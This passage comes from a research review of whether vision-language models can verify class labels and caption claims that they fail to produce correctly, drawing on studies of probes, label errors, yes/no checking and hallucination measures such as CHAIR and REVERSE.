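Other studies also find that models lose more accuracy in their answers than in their visual features. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) measured accuracy on broad and fine categories in the encoder's output, the connector's output, and the written answers. Accuracy was lower for fine categories at every stage, but the drop was much larger in the written answers.

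Yu and colleagues found that the size of this loss depends on the subject. On aerial and satellite images, a probe on Qwen3-VL's visual features was right 96.0% of the time, while the model answered only 71.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly. On ordinary photographs of aircraft, the probe scored 55.7% and the model 92.3%, which Yu and colleagues take to mean that the visual features limit performance on aircraft. But the probe had to choose among all the aircraft types, while the model chose from a short list, so the two scores are not directly comparable. For the aerial images, this difference strengthens the evidence for a loss, because the model did worse than the probe on an easier task.

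The connector can also lose detail. In LLaVA, it reduced a probe's accuracy on bird photographs from 79.8% to 73.2%, and the average loss across five datasets was 3.4 points. Yu and colleagues suggest that vague captions are one cause, since training on captions like "a bird on a branch" doesn't require the connector to preserve the differences between species. When they retrained the connector on text that named the exact categories, the probe's accuracy on birds rose to 75.1%.

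### Which parts of training matter

Ghosh and colleagues built a series of models to measure what each part contributes. They started with a LLaVA-style model that skipped the first stage of training on captions, then made one change at a time:

| Change | Classification accuracy | Accuracy on general image questions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.8% | 39.3% |
| Train the connector on captions first | 57.9% | 41.2% |
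| Use a stronger language model (Qwen2) | 63.0% | 48.3% |
| Use a stronger image encoder (DFN-CLIP) | 68.0% | 49.5% |
| Train the language model on captions too | 73.4% | 49.9% |

Each change raised classification accuracy by about five points, but only the stronger language model made much difference to scores on general questions. This helps explain why developers can improve a model's general scores without making it much better at naming objects. Every model answered in the required format, so the gains do not come from following instructions better.

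The quality of the captions had little effect. Detailed captions by human annotators produced slightly lower classification scores than captions collected from the web. The last stage of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions, also mattered little. Replacing Qwen2-VL's data for this stage with LLaVA's smaller set lowered its score by only 2.4 points.

Even with all four changes, the best model in the series scored 12 points below the version of Qwen2-VL trained on the same instructions. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of this difference to the amount of earlier training, since Qwen2-VL learned from 1.4 trillion tokens and their own models from fewer than a million captioned images. They lacked the resources to test this directly.

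The gain from a better language model is also relevant to a disagreement about where a model's knowledge of categories comes from. Zhang and colleagues emphasise how often each class appears in the multimodal training data. Yu and colleagues found that LLaVA recognised some bird species far better than others even though that data included almost none of them, and they suspect the differences come from the language model's earlier training on text. Both may be right, since a model can learn a species' appearance from captioned photographs and its description from text.

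### Answers that are correct but too general

Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, measured how much models lose when true but general answers, such as "dog" for a pug, count as wrong. They asked 13 models to name objects freely in ten datasets, then scored each answer in several ways. One checked whether the answer contained the label. Another had a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, judge whether the answer fitted the label. The averages below are for Qwen2-VL-7B:

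| Kind of category | Answer contains the label | Llama accepts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Common objects and places | 46.4% | 78.7% |
| Flowers, food and pets | 34.6% | 64.0% |
| Car and aircraft models | 0.8% | 63.0% |

A model's true skill lies between the two columns, because synonyms count as wrong in the first, while answers such as "food" for a Caesar salad get full credit in the second. One version of LLaVA-OneVision got the highest score from Llama on cars and aircraft, 76.7%, even though its answers never contained the label. Its answers also scored low on another measure, similarity in meaning to the labels, so many were probably as general as "car".

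A general answer doesn't show whether the model can name the exact category. A model that answers "albatross" may or may not be able to identify the bird as a Laysan albatross. Conti and colleagues tested this by changing the question. Adding "Be specific." led to more wrong answers of every kind. But naming the subject, for example by asking "What type of flower is in this image?" instead of "What type of object is in this image?", turned an average of 12.5% of the general answers into specific ones, so in those cases the model could give a more precise name than its first answer suggested.

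Some wrong answers described a different part of the picture. Conti and colleagues used another model to tag everything visible in each image and found that 30% to 60% of the wrong answers closely matched one of the tags. The tagging model also makes mistakes, so these figures are approximate.

### Answers outside the list and wrong reference labels

Models also lose points by answering with names that are not on the list of options. Kisel and colleagues gave four models all 1,000 ImageNet class names. LLaVA-OneVision answered with something else for 26.8% of the photographs, Qwen3-VL for 10.5%, GPT-4o for 5.3% and InternVL3.5 for 0.9%. Many of these answers were close to a name on the list, such as "street sign" for "traffic or street sign". Replacing each off-list answer with the class name nearest in meaning raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7%, but InternVL3.5's by only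 0.2 points.

The reference labels were a further problem. Kisel and colleagues had annotators relabel 31,250 photographs from 625 ImageNet classes. They left out most wild animals that only experts can tell apart, so their results say little about albatrosses. The annotators rejected the original label for 9.6% of the photographs and found that another 4.3% showed nothing on the ImageNet list. The table gives each multimodal model's score under whichever way of asking suited it best:

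| Model | Original labels | New labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.1% | 47.9% | +10.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0% | 70.6% | +8.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.3% | 72.6% | +8.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 76.7% | +7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% | +6.0 |
| EVA-02, a conventional classifier | 90.1% | 90.0% | −0.1 |

The new labels cut the gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 from 13.7 to 7.7 points. EVA-02 had learned from ImageNet's original labels and may have learned some of their mistakes. On photographs with a single new label that contradicted the original one, EVA-02 scored 27% and GPT-4o scored 38%.

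Part of the improvement comes from more generous scoring. Kisel and colleagues accept any of the new labels when a photograph has several, and they count every answer as correct when it has none. Without the photographs that have no valid label, PaliGemma 2 would score 45.6% and GPT-4o 81.6%. The annotators also saw suggestions from other models, which may have influenced them.

The new labels contain errors too. Kisel and colleagues had annotators look again at the photographs whose original label had been rejected in the first round. In about half of the cases where GPT-4o's answer differed from the new labels, the annotators adopted its answer or added it to their own, without knowing which answer came from the model.

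### How a wrong reference label can make a good verifier look bad

One ImageNet photograph has the original label "Sussex spaniel", but the annotators identified the dog as a cocker spaniel. A verifier that rejects "This is a Sussex spaniel" is right, but an experimenter relying on the original label would count this as a false rejection. If the experimenter used "cocker spaniel" as the distractor and the verifier accepted it, they would wrongly count a false acceptance.

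Wrong reference labels matter most in tests on images that the classifier missed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs have wrong reference labels. A classifier names 800 of the other 900 correctly and also gives the true name for all 100 mislabelled ones. It scores 80%, and half of the 200 answers marked wrong are correct.

A perfect verifier would accept the reference label for 900 of the 1,000 photographs. If all the distractors are false, its balanced accuracy is 95%. But on the 200 apparent mistakes, it accepts only half of the reference labels, and its balanced accuracy falls to 75%. If the experimenter uses the classifier's answers as the false claims, half of those claims are actually true, so the verifier accepts them and its balanced accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing.

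Kisel and colleagues' figures imply that at least 22% of GPT-4o's answers marked wrong under the original labels were correct under the new ones. A study of whether models can verify what they fail to name should therefore first check that the reference labels of the missed images are correct.

### Four causes of a wrong label

A classifier's answer can count as wrong for four main reasons, and each predicts a different result when the same model has to judge a claim:

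| Cause | Prediction for verification |
|---|---|
| Not seen: the image or the model's visual features lack the detail | The verifier can reject labels that plainly don't fit, but it has to guess between lookalikes |
| Not known: the model has not learned what the named category looks like | The verifier can't confirm the true label, though it may reject a false one that it knows |
| Known but not expressed: the model has the link between name and appearance but doesn't produce the name | The verifier accepts the true label and rejects lookalikes |
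| Wrongly marked: the answer is true but doesn't match the reference label | The verifier may judge correctly and still lose points when the reference label is wrong |

Sometimes a photograph lacks the detail needed to identify a species. Lawrence and colleagues collected 3,253 bird photographs that people on the nature website iNaturalist could identify only to the genus or a broader group, for example because the bird was partly hidden or because only its song would identify the species. A verifier should neither accept nor reject a species name for such a photograph. The models did little better than chance at separating these photographs from ones that show enough detail.

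*Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) found a similar limit in small models. Their accuracy was 11.5 to 22.3 points lower on camera-trap images, which are often blurred or dark, than on clear photographs. The drop was similar for species, genus and family, which suggests that the models lost more than the fine detail that separates related species.

In the same study, the models identified mule deer only 3.1% of the time, because they confused them with another species of the same genus. They identified aardvarks 17.1% of the time, but their wrong answers were scattered across unrelated animals. Few animals look like an aardvark, so the models had probably not learned to recognise it. The mule deer errors may come from poor vision, missing knowledge or both, and a probe can help to separate these causes. If the probe can't tell the two deer species apart either,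 the visual features probably lack the necessary detail. If it can, the model more likely hasn't learned to link those features to the name.

Verification should have a real advantage only when a model encodes the right answer but doesn't output it. The clearest example is the cars that LLaVA never named correctly, though it often ranked the correct name first by probability. Even for these cars, the yes/no answers would have to be more informative than the classifier's own probabilities.

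The gap can also be misleading if answers lose points only for being too general and the distractors are easy. A model only has to recognise an albatross to reject "This is a gull".

We can roughly estimate how common these causes are on ImageNet from Zhang and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, if we assume that each better method also identified every object that the weaker ones did. The model named 23% of the objects. Using its probabilities identified another 25%, which suggests that the model had linked these objects to their names but did not output the names. The probe identified a further 30%, where the visual features were good enough but the link to the name was weak or missing. The remaining 23% would include objects that the visual features did not capture well enough and photographs with wrong reference labels.

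## Can models verify class labels they fail to name?

In a direct test, a model would answer yes/no questions about photographs it had misnamed. Six studies come close to this. Some test a model on the same kind of picture in several question formats, and others use checking to build a better classifier. Part of the apparent benefit of checking often comes from something else, such as easy distractors, a shortlist of names or help from another model.

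### Bird names at three levels of detail

Yu and colleagues asked InternVL3 to judge true/false claims about photographs from CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species. Each false claim used a wrong label from the same taxonomic level as the correct one. At class level, where a false claim might call a bird an insect, InternVL3 judged 99.77% of the claims correctly. At species level, the wrong label came from the same genus, so the model might have to reject "black-footed albatross" for a photograph of a Laysan albatross. Its accuracy fell to 62.48%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

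The multiple-choice questions also took their wrong options from the same genus, and InternVL3 answered 61.18% of them correctly. Yu and colleagues do not state how many options each question had, and the comparison depends on that number. Suppose the model judged each claim by re-solving, which here means choosing a species from the options and comparing its choice with the claim. The table shows the true/false score it would get with its actual multiple-choice accuracy:

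| Options per question | Score from guessing | Expected true/false score from re-solving | Actual true/false score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 70.9% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 25% | 74.1% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 75.7% | 62.5% |

True/false verification scores higher than multiple choice only when there are two options, and then by just 1.3 points. In two more runs, one with more varied wording, the true/false score was higher by 1.7 and 3.1 points. At genus level, verification scored lower even with two options. In one of these runs, InternVL3 got 85.7% of the true/false questions right and 88.1% of the multiple-choice questions.

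This test puts the verifier at a slight disadvantage, because a multiple-choice question lists the possible species and a single claim doesn't. A fairer baseline would use the names InternVL3 gives without answer options. But the paper reports short-answer scores only for LLaVA after training on the bird names, when it got 85.6% right, or 86.3% with a retrained connector.

InternVL3's true/false score would beat re-solving only if the model, naming freely, got fewer than 25% of the birds right, assuming its wrong names never matched the distractor. The threshold would rise to 50% if every genus had three species and every wrong name was one of the other two. In *G2D*, Hao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured 44.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model of similar size, when it had all 200 names to choose from. That figure falls between the two thresholds, so the true/false result doesn't settle whether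 InternVL3 can verify species that it can't name.

LLaVA's accuracy also varied widely between species. When Yu and colleagues paired each photograph with one true and one false claim, LLaVA judged nearly 90% of the claims correctly for some species and only about 30% for others. For the species at 30%, it must have accepted the wrong names more often than the right one, perhaps because it had linked the right name to a different bird. After training on equal numbers of questions about every species, it did well on all species. Verification, like naming, therefore seems to depend on whether the model has learned what a species looks like.

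### Choosing the name most likely to get a "yes"

Atabuzzaman, Zhang and Thomas (2025), in *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models*, classified images with yes/no questions. They showed a model a photograph with a description of one class and recorded the probability of "yes". They repeated this for every class, which took 200 questions for each bird photograph, and chose the class with the highest probability as the answer.

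They compared this with two other methods that used the same descriptions. In repeated multiple choice, the model picks one of five descriptions, and its choice then competes with four new ones until it has seen them all. The other method puts every description into a single prompt. All three methods end with one label out of the same list, so their scores have the same chance level. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B when the descriptions included the class names:

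| Method | Birds | Dogs | Cars | Aircraft | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of "yes" | 53.8% | 58.0% | 75.7% | 49.1% | 67.9% |
| Repeated multiple choice | 53.0% | 46.2% | 65.9% | 52.9% | 67.1% |
| All descriptions at once | 15.2% | 31.3% | 31.6% | 40.0% | 51.5% |

Asking about one species at a time identified the right bird more than three times as often as asking for a choice from the full list. However, repeated multiple choice did almost as well on birds, so most of that gain seems to come from keeping each prompt short. GPT-4o, which handles long prompts better, got 70.5% of the birds right when given all the descriptions at once.

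On dogs and cars, the yes/no method beat repeated multiple choice by 10 to 12 points. When the descriptions included class names, the yes/no method did better on four of the five datasets for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and on all five for Qwen2-VL-7B. Atabuzzaman and colleagues write that repeated multiple choice consistently did better, but their results support this mainly for descriptions without class names.

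Part of that lead may come from errors building up in repeated multiple choice. With 200 species, the model has to pick the right label about 25 times on average. If it had a 97% chance of doing so each time, and its errors were independent, it would end up with the right species only about half the time. In the yes/no method, a slightly low probability for the right label does less harm, as long as no other label scores higher.

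Without the class names, the yes/no method's accuracy on birds fell from 53.8% to 21.3%, even though the descriptions still listed features such as head color and beak shape. A name in the claim may give the model access to knowledge that it doesn't get from the photograph alone, or the model may link the name directly to the bird's appearance. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

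The descriptions also gave the model outside help, because a much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, described ten photographs of each class and a text model combined the results. This help made little difference for birds when the name was present: replacing the new descriptions with older ones lowered the accuracy of repeated multiple choice from 53.0% to 50.1%. For food, accuracy fell from 67.1% to 36.8%.

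### A model that names almost nothing

The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B bear most directly on misnamed images. Atabuzzaman and colleagues compare their methods with free-naming results that they read off the graphs in *Finer*, where LLaVA named about 1.6% of the birds and 0.5% of the cars correctly. Because LLaVA misnamed nearly every car, testing it on all the cars is almost the same as testing it on the ones it misnamed.

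The name for which LLaVA gave the highest probability of "yes" was correct for 36.2% of the car photographs, with 196 names to choose from, and 15.6% of the bird photographs, with 200. Guessing would be correct for about 0.5%. LLaVA can therefore pick out the correct label for many images that it fails to name when asked an open question.

When Zhang and colleagues used the same model's probabilities for the car names instead of its answers, they got 18.2% of the cars right, or 48.8% after correcting for names the model favors regardless of the image. The yes/no result falls between these two figures, even though that test used detailed descriptions, so it doesn't show that the model verifies better than it classifies.

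The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and may have used different photographs. LLaVA may also tend to answer "yes" for some car names regardless of the picture, and subtracting the probability of "yes" without the image might raise the yes/no method's score. The comparison leaves out this correction, which a proper comparison would apply to both methods.

Ranking labels also differs from accepting and rejecting them. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for the right car and 0.94 for ten similar ones. The ranking is correct, but a user who asked about any of the ten would get a wrong answer. A model might also rank the right car first with a probability of only 0.3 and reject it when asked. Atabuzzaman and colleagues don't report how often the models accepted true claims or rejected false ones, so a high score in their table doesn't show that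 a model's yes-or-no answers are reliable.

### How much comes from the shortlist

Hu and Liu, in *Binary Verification for Zero-Shot Vision*, measured the benefits of a shortlist and of checking separately. Their method first turns an open question into a shortlist of candidate answers. A multimodal model then judges each candidate true or false. If it accepts exactly one, that is the answer. Otherwise, it answers a multiple-choice question whose options are the candidates it accepted, or the whole shortlist if it accepted none.

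Most of their tasks don't involve class labels. In one, the model has to find the object that fits a description such as "the red mug on the left". The nearest to labelling asks which animal is in a given cell of a five-by-five grid of pictures. In that task, all the questions offered a list of animals, and the first step was to draw visible lines between the cells. GPT-4o's results were:

| Task | Before the first step | After it, with multiple choice | With true/false questions |
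|---|---|---|---|
| Find the described object | 8.4% | 62.1% | 71.7% |
| Name the animal in a grid cell | 47.2% | 92.2% | 95.0% |
| Give the direction from one place to another on a map | – | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Choose the missing piece of a picture | – | 51.6% | 52.8% |

On the object task, the shortlist added 54 points and checking added less than ten. The shortlist came from YOLO-World, a separate model that detects objects and draws boxes around them. On the animal task, the grid lines added 45 points and checking added less than three. The last two tasks already had a short list of answers, so their gains of 6.2 and 1.2 points came from checking alone.

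Asking more often doesn't fully explain the gain from checking. On the object task, asking the multiple-choice question three times and taking a majority vote raised accuracy only from 62.1% to 63.6%. Some of the gain may come from a less cluttered image, since each true/false question showed a single box, while the multiple-choice question showed all the boxes together.

In the object task, checking helped even when GPT-4o verified poorly. On 45.5% of the images, it accepted more than one box, with an average of 4.2 out of 7.0. Normally only one box contained the described object, so it must have accepted about half of the wrong ones. Yet the final choice from the accepted boxes was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 58.2% for multiple choice with all the boxes. These images contributed about six of the ten points that checking added, and almost all the rest came from images on which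 GPT-4o accepted exactly one box.

The tendency to say yes also affected the jigsaw task, in which the model could choose either of two pieces or reject both. When Hu and Liu told GPT-4o to answer "false" if it was uncertain, its score rose from 52.8% to 56.8%. The instruction probably changed how readily the model accepted a claim more than how well it could see which piece fits. Hu and Liu ran each item eight times, but the task has only 150 items, so the result could differ with other pictures.

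### A shortlist of class names from CLIP

Hao and colleagues applied a related idea to class labels. CLIP first ranks all the class names. If it gives the top name a probability of at least 70%, the system uses that name. Otherwise, Qwen3-VL-8B receives the image and CLIP's top three to ten candidates with their probabilities, and picks one. This is multiple choice in the sense used here, because the model never accepts or rejects a single claim, although Hao and colleagues call it verification.

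| System | Birds | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 55.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, choosing from all the names | 44.7% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, choosing from CLIP's shortlist | 59.5% | 64.2% |
| The same, but only where CLIP is unsure | 63.4% | 68.9% |

The shortlist raised Qwen's accuracy on birds by almost 15 points, but using CLIP alone would have given ten of those points. The prompt includes CLIP's probabilities, so Qwen could match CLIP by copying the most probable name without looking at the photograph. Only the remaining 4.5 points required Qwen's own judgment of the picture.

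The same caution applies to weaker models. The method improved Qwen3.5-0.8B by 27.4 points and LLaVA-1.5-7B by 21.1 over naming the objects unaided. But a model that could not check labels and always copied CLIP's first choice could also show a large improvement over poor free naming. Measuring the benefit of checking would require comparing these systems with CLIP as well.

Some of the gain also comes from a stricter answer format. Without constraints, about 31% of Qwen's answers about aircraft and 30% of those about cars were not on the list of classes. The shortlist method allows only valid names. But the shortlist also limits accuracy, because it omitted the right label for between 2% and 23% of the images in each of four datasets that Hao and colleagues analysed.

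The separate effects of the shortlist and of using it selectively are uncertain, because two sets of results in the paper disagree. In the main results for four of the datasets, letting Qwen choose on every image gives an average of 62.4%, and letting it choose only where CLIP is unsure raises that by almost eight points, to 70.0%. A later comparison, apparently with the same models and settings, shows no gain from selective use, with 67.8% when Qwen chooses on every image and 67.4% when it chooses selectively.

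### Checking a specialist's answer

In *Large Language Models Facilitate Vision Reflection in Image Classification*, An, Kim and Yoon (2026) ask a multimodal model yes/no questions about single class labels. A conventional classifier first lists its five most likely labels for an ImageNet photograph. The multimodal model then considers them in order, answering questions such as "Does the picture have a bathing cap?", and the first label it accepts becomes the answer. The false claims it checks are therefore the classifier's mistakes.

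The table gives accuracy with a corrected set of ImageNet labels:

| Specialist and checker | Specialist alone | Checking every image | Checking only uncertain images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and LLaVA-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-50 and LLaVA-1.6-34B | 77.4% | 76.9% | 79.0% |
| CLIP-L and LLaVA-1.6-34B | 77.0% | 75.6% | 77.5% |

Checking every image made the results worse, but checking only the uncertain ones improved them slightly overall. The improvement was larger on the uncertain images. Where ResNet-50's confidence was below 50%, its accuracy rose from 33.0% to 36.3% with LLaVA-1.5-7B as the checker and to 40.4% with LLaVA-1.6-34B.

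An and colleagues attribute the losses to erratic answers when the model has no clear basis for a verdict. The share of true claims also matters. They tested GPT-4V on 50 randomly chosen images for which ResNet-50's confidence was below 99%, and it accepted 89.7% of the correct labels and rejected 66.7% of the wrong ones. If 95% of a specialist's labels were correct, a checker with these rates would reject about ten correct labels and three wrong ones out of every 100 it checked. If only 33% were correct, it would reject about three correct labels and 45 wrong ones.

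GPT-4V's rates correspond to a balanced accuracy of 78%, but they come from very few images. They match accepting 26 of 29 correct labels and rejecting 12 of 18 wrong ones, so two more rejections would raise the rejection rate by 11 points. If GPT-4V's naming accuracy on these images were close to the 60.6% it got on ImageNet as a whole, re-solving could reach a balanced accuracy of about 80%, and its verdicts would be no better than that. The sample is probably harder than average, so the real limit for re-solving may be lower.

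LLaVA-1.5-7B names only 22.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but it still improved on ResNet-50's uncertain answers. It may recognise labels that it wouldn't have produced. Re-solving could also explain the improvement. If ResNet-50's first choice was wrong and LLaVA's own name for the object matched the second or third, re-solving would correct the answer. It would only need to correct about three more images in every hundred than it spoiled. An and colleagues don't report how LLaVA itself named these images, so both explanations remain possible.

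The results suggest that the benefit doesn't depend on adding a different image encoder. CLIP-L is the encoder inside LLaVA-1.6-34B, yet LLaVA raised CLIP-L's accuracy on uncertain images from 38.2% to 41.7%. However, LLaVA also has a language model and further training, and CLIP still supplies the candidate labels.

One of their examples suggests how a model can rule out an implausible label without knowing the right one. The reference label for a photograph was "microphone", but ResNet-50 labelled it "bathing cap" because a man in the background wore a cap that resembled one. GPT-4V rejected "bathing cap" because the man seemed to be in uniform at some kind of event, far from any water.

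An and colleagues found some support for this explanation inside LLaVA. They matched each visual token to the most similar word in the language model's vocabulary. For a photograph of a man ironing on a busy street, most matches were meaningless, but a few were relevant, including "ironing", "clothes" and "street". When the researchers gave LLaVA a few such words in place of the image, it described the scene in much the same way. These words may be too general to identify an exact class but still show that a proposed label doesn't fit the scene. They would be little help in telling apart two species of albatross photographed over the same sea.

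### Animals with an extra leg

A familiar scene can also lead a model to accept a false claim. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, altered well-known subjects, for example by adding a leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. Their 1,392 images also include changed flags, chessboards, game boards and optical illusions, and grids where one cell breaks the pattern. They asked five models to count the altered feature and, separately, to answer yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?"

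Every model answered all the questions correctly on the original pictures. On the altered ones, the models counted correctly 17.05% of the time and answered yes/no questions correctly 25.11% of the time. With equal numbers of original and altered pictures, their balanced accuracy on the yes/no questions would be about 63%.

The yes/no results are almost exactly what re-solving would produce. A model that counted the legs and compared its count with the claim would wrongly say yes whenever it arrived at the usual number. Vo and colleagues report how often this happened in the counting task, so we can predict how often each model should have rejected the false claim:

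| Model | Counted correctly | Gave the usual number | Expected rejections from re-solving | Actual rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 76.8% | 23.2% | 20.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.6% | 76.6% | 23.4% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9% | 76.6% | 23.4% | 26.1% |
| o3 | 18.5% | 74.8% | 25.2% | 26.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.3% | 73.7% | 26.3% | 29.6% |

The predictions and results differ by at most about three points, so overall the yes/no format gave the models almost no advantage. The figures are averages over seven kinds of picture, so a model may still have counted one way and judged another way on particular images. They therefore don't prove that the models re-solved each question.

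A linear probe on the image encoders reached 95.26% accuracy on the leg-counting task, so missing detail in the visual features does not fully explain the models' errors. The models' expectations seem to have outweighed the information in those features. Removing or changing the background, which gave the models fewer clues to the familiar subject, raised counting accuracy from 17% to 38%. Writing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by two to six points.

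That last result complicates the idea that a name in the claim helps a model look for the right features. The name helped in the experiments with birds and cars, where the named class matched what the model had learned about its appearance. Here, the name made the model more likely to report what such a subject usually looks like. A verifier that relies on the name may therefore do well on typical examples of a class and badly on unusual ones.

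These questions test a number rather than a class label, since the models could easily identify the original animals and logos. Vo and colleagues found similar errors in GPT-5 and Grok-4, but newer models may do better.

### The experiment that is still missing

None of these six studies reports verification results separately for images that the same model misclassified. We can estimate them roughly from the altered pictures, 83% of which the models miscounted. The models rejected the false claim on at least about 10% and at most 30% of those miscounted pictures. The lower figure assumes that every correct count came with a correct yes/no answer. But Vo and colleagues did not ask the matching true question, such as "Is this an animal with 5 legs?", so we can't tell whether the models rejected the false claim because they detected the extra leg.

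A direct test could begin with the bird photographs in CUB-200-2011. The experimenter would ask a model to name the species in each photograph several times, with and without a full list of names, and keep the photographs it misnamed every time. They would also remove photographs with doubtful reference labels and those for which the model's answers were correct but too general. A model that correctly names 45% of the 11,788 photographs would misname about 6,500, so enough should remain for the test.

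The experimenter would then ask about three names for each bird, each in a new conversation: the right species, the wrong species that the model gave, and another species from the same genus. The pattern of answers would help to show what the model was doing:

| What the model does | Right species | Its own wrong answer | Another species in the genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-solves the question | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
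| Recognises only the genus | Accepts and rejects all three equally often | Same | Same |
| Recognises the species once it sees the name | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

Real results would probably be a mixture. Comparing the right species with the other species in the genus would be especially useful. The model named neither, so a preference for the right one would show that it had information about the bird that its answer didn't reveal.

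To test whether the yes/no question added anything, the experimenter would also record how likely the model was to produce each name in the naming task. Both sets of probabilities would need the same correction for names the model favors without seeing the image. The experimenter could then count how often each format ranked the right species above the wrong one. With 1,000 misnamed birds, a five-percentage-point difference between the formats would be about three standard errors if the formats disagreed on 30% of the birds.

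FG-BMK already has most of the material for this experiment, including short-answer, multiple-choice and true/false questions about birds. Researchers would have to run the short-answer questions on models without special training, match the answers to the true/false results for each photograph, and add claims based on the models' own mistakes.

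## Can models catch false statements in captions and other descriptions?

A caption can contain a dozen claims about the objects in a photograph and their colors, numbers and positions, whereas a class label is a single claim. The caption is accurate only if every claim is true. To correct it, someone also needs to know which claims are false.

### Why long descriptions drift from the image

When a model writes a long description, the words it has already written can influence it more than the image does. After "dining table" and "bowl", it may add a fork that isn't there, and that mistake then influences the next sentence. Asking about one object in a separate question avoids this, because the model no longer sees the earlier sentences. Each additional object in a caption is also another chance to make a mistake.

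Training on richer captions can make a model invent more details. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 detailed captions written by a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The share of LLaVA's descriptions that contained something invented doubled on the AMBER benchmark, from 31.2% to 62.7%. Training on the same number of its own captions made almost no difference. The researchers argue that LLaVA can't make out many of the small details that Qwen describes, so it learns to write such details without learning to see them.

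### How many of its own inventions a model can detect

The same researchers had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs from COCO, a dataset in which annotators have marked objects from 80 common categories. They counted the invented objects with a measure called CHAIR. It extracts the objects named in a caption, matches synonyms to the COCO categories, and treats any object that is missing from the annotations as invented. CHAIR has two scores:

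$$\text{CHAIR}_I=\frac{\text{invented objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad
\text{CHAIR}_S=\frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

If a photograph shows a dog on a couch but no clock, and the caption mentions all three, one of the three objects is invented and the whole caption counts as faulty.

The researchers then asked LLaVA about each invented object separately ("Is there a clock in the image?") and deleted the object if the model answered no. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 14.3% to 9.3%.

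LLaVA can therefore detect some of the objects it invents, but these figures imply that it missed most of them. Out of every 100 objects it mentioned, 14.3 were invented. Removing 5.5 of those would bring the invented share down to 9.3%, so LLaVA rejected about 39% of its invented objects.

LLaVA does much better when other people choose the absent objects. It scored an F1 of 85.9% on POPE, the benchmark of yes/no questions about objects. When half the claims are true and half are false, a model with that score accepts at most about a third of the false ones. One likely reason for the difference is that whatever made LLaVA write "clock", such as a round shape on the wall, is still in the picture when it is asked whether there is a clock.

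The researchers also used the annotations to choose which objects to ask about, which a real system could not do. They never asked about the real objects, so we don't know how many of those LLaVA would have rejected. If it rejected 10% of them, checking every object would delete 5.5 invented objects and 8.6 real ones for every 100 mentioned. The share of invented objects would still fall, to 10.2%, but the captions would lose more true statements than false ones. To delete more false statements than true ones, LLaVA would have to reject fewer than 6.4% of the real objects.

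CHAIR doesn't measure this loss because it ignores what a caption leaves out, so a caption that names no objects gets a perfect score. CHAIR also misses wrong colors and positions, and it counts a clock that is in the image as invented if the annotators overlooked it.

The researchers then used self-checking in training. They had LLaVA write several versions of each sentence, scored each version by how confident LLaVA was that the sentence mentioned only things in the image, and trained the model to prefer the better captions. After three rounds, the share of captions with an invented object had fallen from 49.0% to 27.6%. Some of this improvement came from saying less, because LLaVA also mentioned fewer of the objects that were really there, with coverage on AMBER falling from 49.6% to 45.7%.

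Besides using self-checks, the training also rewarded finished captions for quality, but only if all the objects in a caption appeared in the dataset's annotations. After one round, the share of faulty captions fell to 45.6% with the self-checks alone, 44.0% with the reward for finished captions alone, and 32.0% with both. LLaVA's ability to answer questions about single objects improved far less than its captions did, with its score on POPE rising by less than half a point over all three rounds.

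### Checking each phrase during writing

In *Generate, but Verify*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a model called REVERSE to check its descriptions as it writes them, by ending every noun phrase with a marker that means either "confident" or "unconfident". One training example describes an advertisement on the back of a bus, and each phrase in it ends with the confident marker. An altered copy replaces "an advertisement" with "a window", followed by the unconfident marker. The model learns to predict the marker after the false phrase, but the training skips the phrase so that the model doesn't learn to produce it. The full dataset has 1.3 million examples.

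As REVERSE writes a description, it tracks the probability of the unconfident marker. In the bus example, this probability reaches 0.87 after "a window". REVERSE then deletes the phrase, returns to the last confident one and samples again, this time producing "an advertisement". Users can lower the threshold for going back, which reduces false statements but also makes descriptions less detailed. On AMBER, allowing up to 50 rounds of correction improved the results by 15% and used about three times as many tokens.

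This is a more realistic test than the LLaVA caption test, because the system checks every phrase without knowing in advance which ones are false. It can also replace a false phrase instead of only deleting it. LLaVA failed to reject 61% of its own inventions, which suggests that detection isn't easy for a model without special training. Wu and colleagues assume that inventions are hard to prevent but easy to detect, but REVERSE had special training, so its gains don't show that ordinary models verify better than they generate.

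### Small changes to scientific claims

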